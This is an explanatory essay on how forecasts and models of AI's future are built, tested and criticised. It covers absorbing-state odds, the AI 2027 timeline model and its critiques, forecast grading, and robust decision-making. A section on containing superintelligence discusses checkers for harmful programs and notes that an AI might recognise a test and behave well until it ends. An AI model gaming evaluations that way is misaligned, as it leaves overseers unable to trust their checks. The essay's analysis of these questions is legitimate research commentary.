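To calculate the odds of different endings, a modeller needs absorbing states, which are separate states that the world never leaves once it enters them. In the simplest useful case, the world starts unsettled. Each year it has a 3% chance of moving to a good lasting state and a 1% chance of moving to a bad one. These numbers are illustrative.

The chance that the world settles in any given year is 4%, so the average wait is 1/0.04, or 25 years. Whenever it settles, the good state is three times as likely as the bad one:

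P(good) = 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01) = 75%

The table shows what happens when a policy slows things down.

| Yearly chance of good state | Yearly chance of bad state | Average wait | Good in the end | Already bad after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 25 years | 75% | 16% |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 50 years | 75% | 10% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 29 years | 86% | 8% |
| 1.5% | 1% | 40 years | 60% | 19% |

Halving both chances doubles the wait and leaves the final odds unchanged. Delay improves those odds only if it changes the ratio between the two chances. In the last row, delay worsens the odds because it holds back only the good outcome. In the second row, delay lowers the risk over the next 25 years, which may matter a lot to people alive now, but it postpones the good outcome equally.

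A temporary pause works the same way. Suppose nothing can settle during a ten-year pause, and researchers use the time to improve the later ratio from 3:1 to 4:1. The chance of a good ending then rises from 75% to 80%. If the pause itself carries a 0.5% yearly risk of ending in the bad state, perhaps because a secret project succeeds, the chance of a good ending is only 76%.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the world never leaves the good state. Suppose the good state has a 0.1% chance each year of slipping back to the unsettled world, while the bad state is permanent. The world is then certain to end up in the bad state, after 3,100 years on average. Extinction is permanent, but a good arrangement probably needs upkeep. A modeller who treats both as permanent therefore assumes that somebody solves the problem Finnveden and colleagues describe.

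### When the equations have no evidence behind them

The absorbing-state example has two made-up numbers, and the effect of each is easy to see. More elaborate mathematics can hide the same lack of evidence. *Stochastic Modeling of Human Civilization's Future Under Competing AI Influences* (2024), a preprint that includes its full code, represents civilisation as a probability distribution over levels of prosperity and knowledge. The distribution changes over time according to a stochastic partial differential equation, which combines smooth change across those levels with random noise. The preprint concludes that humanity's prospects are balanced and that the "best chances are in the middle".

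The cloud starts in the middle of the map. Starting it in a corner would have favoured that corner early on. The author set all ten parameters by hand, without using data. The terms for movement across the map push the cloud towards less prosperity and less knowledge, but the author never mentions this in the text.

The cloud isn't a probability distribution either. Probabilities over the whole map must add up to 1, but the cloud's values initially add up to about 31. The equation's growth terms then push the value at every point towards 5 (0.10 divided by 0.02). The map measures 20 by 20, so the total moves towards 2,000.

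The preprint's two other models have similar problems. In one, AI gains or loses points for understanding people, and the author raises its chance of success from 10% to 40% and then to 70%. Those choices make the total rise, to about 250 points on average, regardless of how real AI behaves. In the other, a neural network trains on random images with random labels, and the author presents its error curve as a picture of how AI learns.

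*The enrichment paradox* (2026) makes a better attempt at linking equations to observation. It models people's ability to do a task alongside how much of the task they delegate to AI, and concludes that beyond a critical threshold, dependence on AI reinforces itself and becomes irreversible. The rate at which people lose skill comes from measured declines:

β = −ln(1 − decline)/t

If people lost 20% of a skill in one year, β would be 0.22 a year, and at that rate they would have a third of the skill left after five years. New data could show that β is wrong, which isn't true of anything in the 2024 preprint. But a measured decline shows only how fast people lose a skill, not whether they could relearn it, so the claim of irreversibility still depends on the form of the equations. Testing that claim would require studies that remove the AI and track whether people's skills recover.

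## Testing a model: sensitivity, backtests and the forecasting record

A careful reader can find many of a model's faults long before its forecasts come due. These five tests run roughly from the quickest to the slowest:

1. Run the code, and check that it does what the authors describe and reproduces their graphs.
2. Change one parameter at a time and see how far the answer moves.
3. Swap an equation for another that is about as plausible.
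4. Start the model in the past and compare its output with what happened.
5. Record its predictions and score them as the dates arrive.

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* are a good case study because Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors offered money for finding mistakes in their model and have since graded their own predictions.

### An outside check of the AI 2027 model

In June 2025, two months after the scenario came out, the blogger titotal published a long critique of the timeline model released with it. The model used two methods to forecast when a superhuman coder, an earlier and stricter version of the Automated Coder (AC) milestone, would arrive. One extended METR's trend in time horizons. The other estimated when AI would reach the top score on a benchmark of AI research tasks, then added time for the gaps between such a benchmark and real work.

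titotal ran the model backwards and got an implausible history of AI research. The fault lay in how the code filled in AI's effect on research between the present and the superhuman coder, which was to make the total pace of progress grow exponentially. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research today, and this factor itself doubles with each step of progress. One step ago the factor was 1, so AI made no difference. Two steps ago it was 0.5, which would mean that early AI halved the speed of the people using it. A reader suggested keeping the human contribution constant and letting only AI's part grow. The factor would then have been 1.5 one step ago and 1.25 two steps ago, and could never fall below 1.

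Correcting this part of the code moved the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder back by about nine months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's team also fixed errors found by another critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few other improvements. Using Lifland's parameters, the changes together moved the median in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. Counted from April 2025, the median wait nearly doubled, from 28 months to 55. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid each critic $500 and called revisions like this normal in a young field.

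Members of the *AI 2027* team had plotted the time horizons of new AI systems against a curve that they presented as the forecast's prediction. The curve actually came from a simplified version of the model that handled AI's effect on research only crudely, if at all. New data could therefore fit the curve without supporting the model behind the forecast. Lifland apologised for the graph.

One reader complained that the technical details were free parameters adjusted to suit the authors' intuitions. Lifland said he had tried not to do this but accepted that he probably had to some extent. He and his colleagues argued that using a flawed model alongside intuition was better than using intuition alone. That is a reasonable defence of building the model, but it doesn't show how much of a forecast comes from data. The equations matter more than the bugs in determining that.

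### A curve that hardly needs a starting point

titotal's main objection to the equations concerned the version in which time horizons grow faster than exponentially. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings to come, however many there are, take ten times as long as the first. The horizon therefore becomes infinite on a date that doesn't depend on how long it is today.

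The table starts from METR's figure of 27 hours and from two much shorter horizons. The first doubling takes 3.6 months in every case.

| Horizon today | Months to one working year, steady doublings | Months to one working year, doublings 10% quicker each time | Months to an infinite horizon, doublings 10% quicker each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 22 | 17 | 36 |
| 27 minutes | 44 | 26 | 36 |
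| 27 seconds | 65 | 31 | 36 |

Someone who believed that today's best AI could manage only 27-second tasks would still forecast an infinite horizon in three years. The forecast depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve and very little on the measurement of what AI can do now.

titotal also asked what the last stretch of the curve would look like in practice. With the model's median parameters and the acceleration starting immediately, AI would go from tasks of 1,000 working years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks. Developers could hardly gather new data or train a new system in that time. The team answered that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as making plans and noticing mistakes. AI that had learned these well enough for a thousand-year project would need to learn little more for a longer one. They admitted that their reasoning had been underdeveloped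 when they published, but concluded that they should have given this version more than its original 45% of the weight.

Neither side could appeal to data, because no AI had a horizon anywhere near that long. titotal showed, and the team agreed, that several differently shaped curves fit the existing measurements about equally well but lead to very different dates.

### Changing one parameter at a time

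In the AI Futures Model, which replaced the 2025 model, the same disagreement is about the value of a single parameter, the doubling difficulty growth factor. This parameter determines whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder. In a research note for METR, Kwa reported that changing it alone could move the predicted arrival of the AC from 2028 to 2049.

Kwa's test found that one parameter in a 33-parameter model can outweigh most of the others, so the model may draw on less evidence than the number of parameters suggests. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project gave this problem as a reason for adding forecasts based on coding uplift and revenue. Its forecasters still expect uplift to grow somewhat faster than exponentially, but they think this assumption matters much less there.

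Kwa also tested his own eight-parameter model. He fixed one parameter at a series of values, drew the others at random and recorded the median date of 99% automation each time. The two parameters that mattered most were how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much more effective compute AI needs to take over more of the work. For the second, Kwa assumes that going from half of the tasks to 73% takes between about 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year and AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026, 99% automation comes 3.0 years later at the low end of that range and 8.4 years later at the high end. With the compute requirement at its midpoint, lowering the starting share from 50% to 25% lengthens the wait only from 5.1 years to 6.3.

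The relative importance of labour and computing power, which critics argue about a lot, made little difference in Kwa's model because both grow very quickly over the next decade. That result wouldn't carry over to Davidson and Houlden's simulation, where computing power stays fixed.

The result of a sensitivity test depends on the ranges tried as well as the model. Any parameter looks unimportant if a modeller varies it only over a narrow range. Varying one parameter at a time can also miss the effect of changing several together. Kwa found that steep diminishing returns alone delay the median only to 2034, and concluded that a date after 2036 would also require slow automation.

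Sensitivity tests also don't change a model's equations. Most of the five-year gap between the forecasts of the 2025 model and its successor came from rebuilding the equations, so changing the older model's parameters would not have revealed it. Kwa's simpler model partly addresses this limitation. He changed several equations at once and still got similar dates for near-full automation.

### Why past data can't settle much

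Weather forecasters can check a new model against decades of weather records. Kwa wanted to run his model on data from before 2026 but thought it probably wasn't feasible. The main effect in the model is AI automating AI research, and there was very little of that before 2025.

Running Kwa's equations backwards shows that the effect would have been faint. The table uses the midpoints of his ranges, a labour exponent of 0.2 and the assumption that effective compute was already growing 13-fold a year.

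| Date | Share of research tasks AI could do | Extra research output due to automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 4% | 0.8% |
| January 2024 | 9% | 1.9% |
| January 2025 | 20% | 4.5% |
| January 2026 | 38% | 9.9% |
| At 99% automation | 99% | 151% |

Nobody can measure software progress accurately enough to notice a difference of 1 or 2%. A model that left out automation would have fitted the record up to 2024 just as well, but its forecasts for 2030 would be very different. Data from those years can test other parts of a model, such as the growth rate of computing power. Later researchers used such data to find the error in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress.

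A backtest is still worth running because a model that fails one has something wrong with it, and titotal's backtest revealed a real bug. Passing is much weaker evidence that the model is right. After the fix, the faster-than-exponential version matched past time horizons much better, and the exponential version matched them worse. The team attributed the good match to luck, since they hadn't tested the model on past data before publishing it. They also pointed out that the time-horizon record is noisy and combines three benchmarks with different properties.

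### Grading AI 2027

The scenario made dated predictions about benchmark scores, company revenue, computing power and many other measures, so its authors could start scoring it within a year. For each measure, they calculated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. If progress predicted to take six and a half months takes ten, the pace is 65%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave roughly that overall figure in February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In July they added a note that newer data suggested about 75%. By August, the AI Futures Project put the figure between 70 and 90%, depending on which measures were included and how they were averaged. The rise didn't come only from changes in the world, because the August evaluation dropped some old predictions, including those about benchmark scores in mid-2025.

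The February result also depended on the choice of average. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo considered this method a worse indicator.

Dividing the scenario's timings by the actual pace of progress, as a fraction of the scenario's pace, gives revised dates. In the scenario, AI progresses from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Coding automation would come in mid-2027 at 75% and in early 2028 at 60%. These dates assume that the relative pace stays constant. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would make the later dates too early unless AI's help made up for it.

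An average also doesn't show which predictions failed. In February, the team estimated that AI's speed-up of software research was advancing at 17% of the predicted pace, while revenue was at 80% and later overtook the prediction. The 17% was low partly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping at the scenario's start. It was still the most important number, because the explosive progress in the scenario's second half depends on AI speeding up research. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction could have been on schedule without making that progress any more likely.

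The written predictions also had mixed results. The team thought its chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The next chapter predicted that China would merge its AI projects and buy computing power as a national priority, which doesn't seem to have happened. But its prediction of a six-month gap between the best American and Chinese models was close to the estimated gap of seven months. The biggest numerical miss was public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey the team had chosen to measure it.

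*AI 2027* does much worse on a different measure. Using data about work inside companies, Naam calculated that the scenario's 80% time horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 114 times as long as Google's. The doubts about Naam's internal data apply here too, but the data would have to understate the companies' horizons by nearly seven doublings for the scenario to match.

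### Which forecasters did best

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred for most of this period, but many forecasters predicted slower progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Todd's own projections for the end of 2026, published in March 2025 and based on existing trends continuing, were also too low.

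Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd says they were off by just a little. In his view, a reader who took their six-month forecasts to mean six to 18 months would have done well. That standard is generous, since it allows a forecast to be wrong by a factor of three.

The comparison is evidence against the common assumption that company leaders' forecasts are just marketing, but it can't establish who has the best method. Progress sped up during these 18 months, which pushed nearly every outcome in the same direction, so anyone inclined to expect fast progress would have scored well, whatever their reasons. If progress had slowed, the ranking might have reversed. The dozens of scored questions are therefore closer to one observation. The superforecasters' result does suggest that skill at predicting elections and wars doesn't transfer easily to AI.

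### How the forecasts moved

The table tracks the forecasts of two members of the AI Futures Project. The milestones are the AC, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The early dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the AC dates for January and April 2026 come from Kokotajlo and colleagues.

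| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | TED-AI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | TED-AI | About 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
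| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

Both men moved their dates later for nine months and then earlier for ten. Some of the changes followed news about AI, such as the shorter doubling times for horizons that METR reported in early 2026. Others followed work on the model itself. Lifland moved from 2031 to 2033 partly because of the corrections that titotal and Johnson had prompted, and his move to 2035 came from early results of the new model. Forecasters who respond to evidence should sometimes move their dates later and sometimes earlier, but these revisions were large compared with the time remaining. Kokotajlo's median for the AC was almost four years away in January 2026 and 15 months away by August.

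The rows aren't perfectly comparable. Until August, some team members assumed that the dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and others assumed that they didn't. Since then, all the dates have assumed that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

Several newspapers made a related mistake in January 2026 when they reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast from 2027. They had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median of the new one. His median had moved later, but from 2028. A distribution with a long tail of late dates has a median well after its most likely year, so comparing the two can show an apparent delay even when the forecast has not changed.

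### The November surprise

By late 2026, AI was helping with enough research for its effect to show up in data, and METR's assessment of Anthropic gave modellers their first serious chance to test that part of their equations. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the current acceleration. Applying that share to the extra 0.9 gives

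1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

Lifland and colleagues therefore estimated that AI alone was speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold. In their forecasts from less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large in November 2026 had less than a 4% chance, even in the most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's parameters.

It was also ahead of *AI 2027*. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), explains that the team used its model to reproduce the scenario's approximate course, which reached 1.7 in about April 2027. Reality reached that level five months earlier. Nine months before that, AI's effect on research had been one of the measures on which reality lagged furthest behind the scenario.

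Praise for the record had also come too soon. In August, Lifland had written that his own 2030 date for the superhuman coder looked better than the 2025 model's earlier date, and that he was glad he had chosen a later date to allow for unknown mistakes. If AI does replace human researchers in 2027, the uncorrected model's date of August 2027 will have been closer than the corrected date of November 2029, despite its bugs. Two errors can happen to cancel and produce an accurate date, but nobody can count on them to cancel again.

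### Filtering the runs

The team kept the model and its parameter distributions but threw away every run in which AI's speed-up didn't match the new estimate. This is a standard way to update a Monte Carlo simulation. The remaining runs have the parameter combinations most compatible with the evidence, and their later course is the new forecast. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of runs had reached a speed-up of 1.7 by then.

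The table compares the result with simpler methods from the same post.

| Method | Median date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's August forecast | About the end of 2028 |
| Runs filtered to match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste improves at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift per point of general capability keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
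| The share of work that Anthropic has automated keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| Employees' reports of their own speed-up keep rising | Mid-2028 |

Adding a second condition, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, made the filtered dates later. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means AI's contribution doubled about every 3.3 months, but most runs that passed the first filter were accelerating even faster.

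Filtering can only choose among futures the model can produce. If the equations are wrong, the surviving runs may be ones in which extreme parameters happen to compensate for the error, and they may not keep doing so. Suppose that before November there was a 10% chance that some quite different model was right, under which a speed-up this large had a 40% chance. Seeing one raises the chance that the different model is right to about 53%. A result this unlikely under the original model should make its users doubt the model as well as its parameters.

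Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model by considering different parameter values and different equations, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One clue is that in the median case among the surviving runs, AI's research taste matched a median researcher's by September 2026, years earlier than the original model had projected with Kokotajlo's parameters. In October, Jaffe and Sherburn also measured faster progress in taste.

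Some possible causes were on record in August, when the AI Futures Project published Brendan Halstead's list of things the model left out. The list included early results in which AI matched human experts at research taste on checkable tasks. Halstead also wrote that the model's figures for computing power dated from the previous December, before he raised his expectations for AI investment. He gave reasons for a later date too, including that poor judgement or alignment problems might hold back automated coding. Nobody could tell which omissions mattered most until November.

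### Relying on evidence that outsiders can't see

The filter used 1.7 as a fixed value, although it came partly from a guess. An overall pace of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. If AI's share of the acceleration stays at 80%, those paces imply speed-ups of 1.24 and 2.6. If the pace is 1.9 but AI's share is only half, the speed-up is 1.45.

Under the model, there was a serious chance that the estimate was wrong. Suppose an assessor always notices a real 1.7-fold speed-up and mistakenly reports one in 10% of other cases. If the chance of a real speed-up was 4% before the report, it is only 29% afterward. Being confident in the speed-up requires believing either that METR makes such mistakes less often than this or that the 4% was far too low.

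Outsiders can't do much to check these figures. Anthropic published the trend in its benchmark scores, which supports the 1.9, but 凤凰网 reports that the company withheld its estimates of algorithmic progress and key figures on research inputs. There is much less public evidence for the 80%, and so for the 1.7. METR was open about the redactions and listed the important evidence it could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the question.

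In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) withdrew his earlier support for the conclusion that AI caused most of the acceleration. His calculation had assumed that AI made each researcher seven times as fast. In the usual models, research speed grows only with the square root of the number of staff, so this speedup has the same effect as having 49 times the staff. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI, and Tadepalli doubts its researchers would accept that.

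OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was that losing 40% of a team's headcount would be a fair trade for using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same square-root rule, that is a speed-up of about 1.3-fold, which would raise the overall pace of progress by only 10 to 12%. This figure leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 was already giving, so it understates the benefit of AI as a whole. Tadepalli thinks the true uplift was higher. He would attribute about as much of Anthropic's acceleration to computing power for experiments as to help from AI, because doubling that computing power relative to its trend would speed up progress 1.24-fold even if AI's help stayed the same.

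Tadepalli also objects that an assessment of AI research gives no evidence on whether automated researchers would quickly produce AI that beats experts in every other field. That link is an assumption of the filtered model, so the model can't be used to test it. He adds that Google DeepMind has caught up with its rivals' public models although its reported research automation looks more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's, which would be strange if AI's help with research already determined which company leads.

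In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He also thinks many of them should have moved their dates months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going. This is a fair complaint about any forecast that shifts by more than a year after one report, since either the report was unusually informative or the forecaster had given too little weight to what people already knew.

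The November forecasts can be checked fairly soon, since an SAR arrives by February 2027 in half of the filtered model's runs, and the slowest of the simpler methods gives a date of mid-2028. But the forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose, and Anthropic has since postponed a training run. If 2027 ends without an SAR, anyone assessing the forecasts will have to judge whether such measures explain the delay. Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by two to three days, so on that estimate it would explain little.

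## Limits that better data would not remove

Better measurements or more careful code would have prevented many of the errors described so far. Some critics think models of AI's future would fail even without such mistakes. They argue that people can't predict a mind more capable than their own, that no procedure can determine what every program will do, that publishing a forecast changes the outcome, and that every model may omit the decisive event. These arguments are partly right, but they rule out less than they seem to.

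### Predicting a more capable agent

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes "an opaque wall across the future", a point past which existing models stop working because minds greater than ours drive progress. Science fiction writers had already met this problem. When Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, tried to write about a superhuman mind, the editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story. Vinge still forecast the timing, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. On this view, we may be able to forecast reliably when AI will reach a threshold, but not what will follow.

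Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a website about AI theory, uses Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, to explain the reasoning. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't always have predicted its moves.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues by contradiction that no person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could predict them could also make the same decisions and would therefore be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

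The proof applies only to someone who predicts all the decisions unaided. A beginner can often guess that a grandmaster will recapture after losing a queen, without being able to play like one. Someone can also find a chess program's next move by running a copy of it, without understanding chess. Yampolskiy also accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance.

Predicting an outcome doesn't always require predicting the steps. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky can't guess Garry Kasparov's moves but still expects Kasparov to beat a weaker grandmaster. Similarly, a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend may not know the route but can be confident of arriving. Both predictions depend on knowing what the other person wants and that they are good at getting it. The formula for chess ratings also predicts results without any information about moves. It gives a player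 rated 400 points above an opponent an expected score of about 91%.

Arbital makes the point more precisely with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. A spectator writes down a probability for each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The spectator's prediction of the next move is the same for both players, but the spectator would bet on Deep Blue to win and on RandomBlue to lose. A move that seemed unlikely is probably strong if Deep Blue chose it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue did.

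Growth models of AI research use the same kind of knowledge as chess ratings. They estimate how fast software will improve without predicting any particular invention, so Vinge's argument isn't a strong objection to them, though it is a stronger one to models of what a superintelligence would do. The rules of chess fix the players' goal, but an AI's goals are among the things Carlsmith and other risk modellers are most unsure about.

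We can make some predictions without knowing an AI's goals. Almost any ambitious plan needs energy, so according to Arbital, capable agents can be expected to gather it whatever their goals are. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, suggests using the laws of physics to exclude some futures. Bostrom proposed working out which values the creators of the first superintelligence would probably hold, since each set of values would lead the world towards a different lasting state. But his approach works only if the creators manage to give the AI their values.

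The chess comparison also assumes that the smarter player reliably wins. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that wars and elections may be too complex for anyone to predict or control, however clever they are. If so, even someone who knew a superintelligence's goals could not predict its success as confidently as they could predict Deep Blue's at chess.

### What the computability theorem rules out

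Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, base their argument on the halting problem, which also makes AIXI impossible to build. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. They use this to show that a perfect test for harmful programs is impossible:

1. Suppose somebody has a checker that correctly determines whether any given program, run on any given input, would harm people.
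2. Take any program T and write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if T stops, and causes none if T runs forever.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T stops. T could be any program, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that no single procedure could always contain it. The same reasoning applies to most other questions about what programs do. For example, no procedure can determine for every program whether it is superintelligent.

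The proof is correct, but it applies to a checker that must work on every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, points out that engineers only need to check the particular programs they build. It compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers have also proved that some complicated software, including an operating system, works as intended.

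Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of the "busy beaver", the simple machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. No procedure can identify the busy beaver of every size, but mathematicians can identify it for some sizes. When the paper came out, about 40 machines with five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur mathematicians resolved the remaining cases and proved that the long-standing record holder was the five-state busy beaver.

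CSER adds that engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this would help, because current proof methods work only on highly restricted programs, and an AI useful against epidemics or poverty would have to respond to the whole state of the world. That is a serious practical difficulty, but the theorem doesn't show that it can't be overcome.

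The theorem has even less bearing on forecasting. Forecasts usually have a deadline, and anyone can find out whether a program does something within a billion steps by running it for a billion steps. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to simulate an AI together with the world it acts on. Forecasters also don't need certainty, and Alfonseca and colleagues accept that a checker could be right most of the time. If 20% of systems are harmful and a checker gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, a system that passes has only about a 0.25% chance of being harmful. It is hard to know, though, whether the error rate is still 1% for an AI that recognises the test and behaves well until it is over.

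### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts about AI, unlike forecasts of an asteroid's path, can change the outcome they predict, because companies and governments react to them. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity. Their main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a planning target, and Gordon Moore later said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't match its pace.

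A published warning can make itself inaccurate by prompting people to take precautions. Suppose a disaster has a 30% chance if nobody reacts, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough precaution to lower that chance by half a point. If a forecaster publishes 30%, the chance falls to 15%, so the forecast is too high. Publishing 20% would be accurate, because it would lower the chance by ten points, to 20%.

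In some cases, no published forecast can be accurate. Suppose the chance of disaster is 30% if governments do nothing, and they act only on forecasts of 25% or more, with measures that cut the chance to 5%. Publishing 30% would lower the true figure to 5%, while publishing 5% would leave it at 30%. Better data can't help, because the forecaster in this example already knows everything relevant.

A conditional forecast avoids the problem by giving a separate probability for each response, for example 30% if governments do nothing and 5% if they act. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for another reason: officials can't tell from a single probability whether anything they do would change it.

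Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition is not met. If governments act and nothing bad happens, the 30% forecast remains untested, and the public may not be able to tell a successful warning from a false alarm. Forecasters' track records will therefore be least useful for judging the warnings that people took most seriously.

Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. Predictions of rapid progress attract money and talent, which speed up progress. Some versions of the two-country race model have two stable outcomes, one where both countries pause and one where both race. In those versions, a widely believed forecast that the other side will race could be enough to start a race.

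### Events outside the model

A Monte Carlo simulation can combine its parameters in millions of ways, but it can't produce an event that its equations leave out. Vinge expected the arrival of superhuman AI to be an unforeseen event of this kind, perhaps surprising even researchers who thought they were making minor adjustments. Scenario writers can include stranger events than a simulation can, but only if somebody thinks of them.

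A modeller can allow for events the model leaves out. Suppose a model gives an outcome a 60% chance, and the modeller thinks there is a 25% chance that something outside the model will determine the result. The overall chance is then between 45% and 70%, depending on how likely the outcome would be in that case. Better data for the model's parameters might change the 60%, but the range would still be 25 percentage points wide. Its width comes from a guess about how much the model misses, and AI modelling is so recent that there are few past surprises to base that guess on.

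A model's concepts may be wrong, as well as its list of events. Sarma and colleagues discuss the objection that human-level AI isn't a single threshold, because AI can be expert at one thing and very bad at another. A system that beats people in 80% of fields could be close to beating them in all fields or very far from it, depending on what the remaining 20% involves. They reply that "better than people at everything" is still a clear definition. That is true, but the definition gives forecasters little help in measuring how far AI still has to go.

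### Comparing policies without a single forecast

Under deep uncertainty, analysts can't agree on the probabilities or even on the right model. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method called robust decision-making for such cases. It aims for better decisions rather than better predictions, according to Lempert (2025) in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

The method starts with policies instead of a forecast. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* (British Society for the Philosophy of Science) gives a flood-defence example in which planners test several possible walls against many plausible futures. The failures may suggest a new design, or show that the planners need to distinguish futures they had grouped together. The planners then repeat the tests until they understand the trade-offs.

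The table applies this idea to AI policy. The scores and probabilities are invented, and higher scores are better. Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score any listed policy gets in the same future.

| Policy | Progress stalls (20%) | Gradual and safe (40%) | Fast and safe (30%) | Fast and dangerous (10%) | Expected value | Worst score | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
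| No new limits | 60 | 80 | 100 | 0 | **74** | 0 | 60 |
| Inspect AI companies and prepare to pause | 55 | 75 | 85 | 40 | 70.5 | 40 | **20** |
| Cap AI development now | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 51 | **50** | 50 |

Three reasonable decision rules lead to three different policies. Adding no new limits has the highest expected value, which is the average score weighted by probability. Choosing by expected value assumes that the probabilities are reliable enough to act on and that gains in one future can make up for a disaster in another. If the dangerous future were more than about 17% likely, with the other probabilities kept in proportion, preparing to pause would have the highest expected value instead. Estimates of catastrophic risk fall on both sides of that figure, so people who use this rule could still disagree about the policy.

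Capping development has the best worst case. Choosing a policy on that basis requires no probabilities, but it ignores what a policy could gain in the other futures. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods used in climate economics, says this approach often gives results that are too conservative.

The rule of minimizing maximum regret favors preparing to pause, which isn't the best policy in any column but is never more than 20 points behind the best. This rule doesn't use probabilities either, but it assumes that a point means the same in every future and that the analyst has listed the right policies. The list matters because adding even a losing policy can change which of the others wins. Suppose the analyst adds a total ban that scores 20, 10, 0 and 95. The ban loses because its maximum regret is 100. But its 95 in the dangerous future raises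 the maximum regret of preparing to pause from 20 to 55, so the cap now has the smallest maximum regret, at 50.

Robust decision-making often uses a looser rule, robust satisficing, which looks for a policy that does acceptably well in most or all futures. If 40 is acceptable, the cap and preparing to pause both pass in every future. If the standard is 50, only the cap does. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask why anyone should settle for an acceptable policy instead of looking for the best one, and whether the rule relies on hidden probabilities. The table suggests that it can. Counting the futures in which a policy succeeds gives each of them the same weight, and including the dangerous future implies that it is likely enough to matter. Without the column for that future, having no new limits would be the best policy under the first three rules.

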